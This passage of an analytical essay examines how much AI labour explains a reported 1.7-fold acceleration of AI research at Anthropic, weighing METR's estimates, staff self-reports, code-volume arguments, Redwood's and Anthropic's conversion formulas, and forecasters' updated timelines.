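The split affects what METR's finding implies about future progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace without hitting a compute bottleneck, and that this rules out the strongest claims that experiments limit research. But if experiment compute grew along with labour, nobody has yet observed the effect of labour alone. On Tadepalli's figures, labour's direct effect was a factor of 1.36, which is much weaker evidence against a bottleneck.

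How much of the acceleration is due to AI also affects whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold in its safety policy. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. A large contribution from experiment compute would complicate Cotra's reading but not refute it, because automation need only be a plausible explanation for the doubling.

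### What staff feel and what trials measure

We can also check the 80% figure against the size of the labour uplift. If software supplies two thirds of progress and labour has an exponent of 0.55, a 1.7-fold speed-up requires a labour uplift of about 3.7-fold when experiment compute stays on its old path. If the company scales compute as Tadepalli describes, about 2-fold is enough. Both figures would be higher after months of fast progress, because ideas get harder to find.

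Anthropic staff reported gains at least that large, about fourfold in the March 2026 poll and about 12-fold by the autumn. The two figures come from different exercises, but taken literally they imply that uplift tripled in roughly seven months, doubling every four or five months. In the March poll, staff compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, which is hard to imagine after a year or more of using it daily.

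METR has particular reason to distrust such answers, because developers in its early-2025 trial believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually slowed them by about 20%. They overestimated their speed by a factor of nearly 1.5. Correcting for the same error would reduce a reported fourfold gain to about 2.7-fold and a 12-fold gain to about 8-fold. This correction is rough, because those developers had little experience with AI tools and nobody knows whether the error grows or shrinks as the tools improve.

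METR's follow-up trial is too unreliable to use for a newer correction. The developers' refusal to work without AI is weak evidence of a real benefit, though people may also prefer AI because it makes work more pleasant. According to Kwa, a wide range of engineers and researchers reported an uplift of around 2 in a separate METR survey. A higher figure is plausible at Anthropic, where staff have better models and more practice, but METR has no trial that confirms it.

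### What eight times the code implies

Kwa tries to avoid self-reports by starting from the eightfold rise in code per person at Anthropic. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI does not help with the other half. In a Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights, eight times the code and the same amount of other work give √8, or about 2.83, times the research output.

One objection is that more code may be worth little without more thinking and planning. Kwa answers that researchers choose how to spend their time. If coding faster were of little use, they would code less and think more, so code output could rise eightfold only if AI had made each hour of coding far more productive. The table shows some of the possibilities, with a higher elasticity meaning that code can more easily replace other work.

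| Elasticity between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes, partly because code happened to rise by a factor close to e², or 7.4, where the effect of the elasticity nearly cancels out. The elasticity would matter more if code had risen threefold or thirtyfold.

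The quality of the code is a bigger problem than the formula. AI may speed up low-stakes code more than important code, which lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also writes longer code, and in METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83, Anthropic's real increase in code would be 4.4-fold and the uplift would be about 1.8 to 2.1.

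Some of the code is also barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR now build diagrams and web pages that they would never have written by hand. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of what remains after trimming is worthless, useful code has risen 2.7-fold and the uplift is only 1.6. But Kwa also assumes that AI gives no help outside coding. If it made other work 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5, which seems reasonable, though a figure below 2 is more plausible than Kwa suggests.

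Kwa also gives the code figures by quarter, so we can check METR's view that AI's role grew. The next table applies the square-root rule to these figures and then Redwood's conversion, with software supplying two thirds of progress. The last column compares AI's effect with a full doubling on a logarithmic scale.

| Quarter | Code per person, relative to 2021–2024 | Labour uplift | AI's effect on overall progress | Share of a doubling |
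|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 | 1.2 times | 25% |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 | 1.4 times | 50% |
| Q2 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 | 1.5 times | 60% |

AI could therefore explain only a small part of a doubling in late 2025, as METR concluded, but more than half of one by the spring. An uplift of 3.7 by October, enough for a 1.7-fold speed-up, would continue the trend. These estimates are optimistic because they count every line of code at full value and leave out the months that research needs to reach a finished model. The growth in AI's share is better supported than its size in any quarter.

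### Why four times the output may not double progress

By Redwood Research's conversion, a fourfold uplift nearly doubles progress, whereas Anthropic said that doubling progress would require an uplift of roughly 40-fold. Anthropic also said in April that AI was helping mostly with engineering, not with judgement about research.

That last remark probably explains most of the disagreement. Redwood's uplift applies to all of a researcher's work, and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt doubted that Anthropic had achieved a fourfold gain of that kind. Staff answering a survey may instead have been thinking of the engineering projects where they used AI most. If engineering is 45% of a researcher's work and AI helps with nothing else, a fourfold gain in engineering output makes the researcher only about 1.9 times as productive. Greenblatt's formula requires a 5.3-fold uplift for a doubling. On the same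 assumptions, that would take a 40-fold gain in engineering output, which is almost exactly Anthropic's figure.

The 45% is chosen to make the two estimates agree, so the match does not prove that this is what Anthropic meant, but it shows that the estimates need not contradict each other. *My picture of the present in AI* makes a similar reduction, from a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering to a 1.15- to 1.2-fold speed-up in overall progress.

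METR's autumn estimate gives a rough test of the two conversions. The table's right-hand column uses Redwood's formula with the labour exponent lowered to 0.25, so that a 40-fold gain doubles progress.

| Gain in output that staff report | Progress by Redwood's conversion | Progress by Anthropic's conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.75 times | 1.3 times |
| 12-fold | 2.9 times | 1.6 times |
| 40-fold | 5.4 times | 2 times |

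For a reported gain of 12, Anthropic's conversion gives a result close to the 1.7 derived from METR's figures, while Redwood's is far too high. The most likely reason is that staff overestimate their gains or report them only for the work where AI helps most. A low exponent happens to correct for this. Ideas getting harder to find would also reduce the effect of a 12-fold uplift, as Cotra argues. Redwood's formula could therefore still be right for a true uplift across all of a researcher's work, but self-reported gains should be heavily discounted before they go into it.

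### A speed-up that forecasters thought unlikely

A 1.7-fold effect surprised people who had modelled this closely. The AI Futures Project had updated its forecasts less than three months before METR published, and even the most aggressive version, based on Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7 times by November 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report.

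The forecasters responded mainly by changing their forecasts. They all now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, and they name METR's report as their biggest reason. But the low prior probability is also a reason to doubt the estimate. Suppose METR's method would produce a result this high 60% of the time if the effect were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Someone who started at 4% should move to 20%. A reader who trusts the redacted evidence more should go higher, but outsiders can't judge how much higher.

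Lifland and colleagues could not establish why their model had predicted wrongly. They think each extra point on the ECI must recently have been adding more to research productivity than before. In one version of their forecast, they assume that AI multiplied the pace of progress by 1.2 in May 2026 and by 1.7 in November. By Redwood's conversion, labour uplift would have risen from about 1.6 to 3.7 in those six months.

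Davidson also concludes that better models have raised research productivity more than expected, but points out that progress was faster partly because reinforcement learning made gains easier to find. Anyone who attributes less of the acceleration to AI's labour has to attribute more of it to gains being easier to find.
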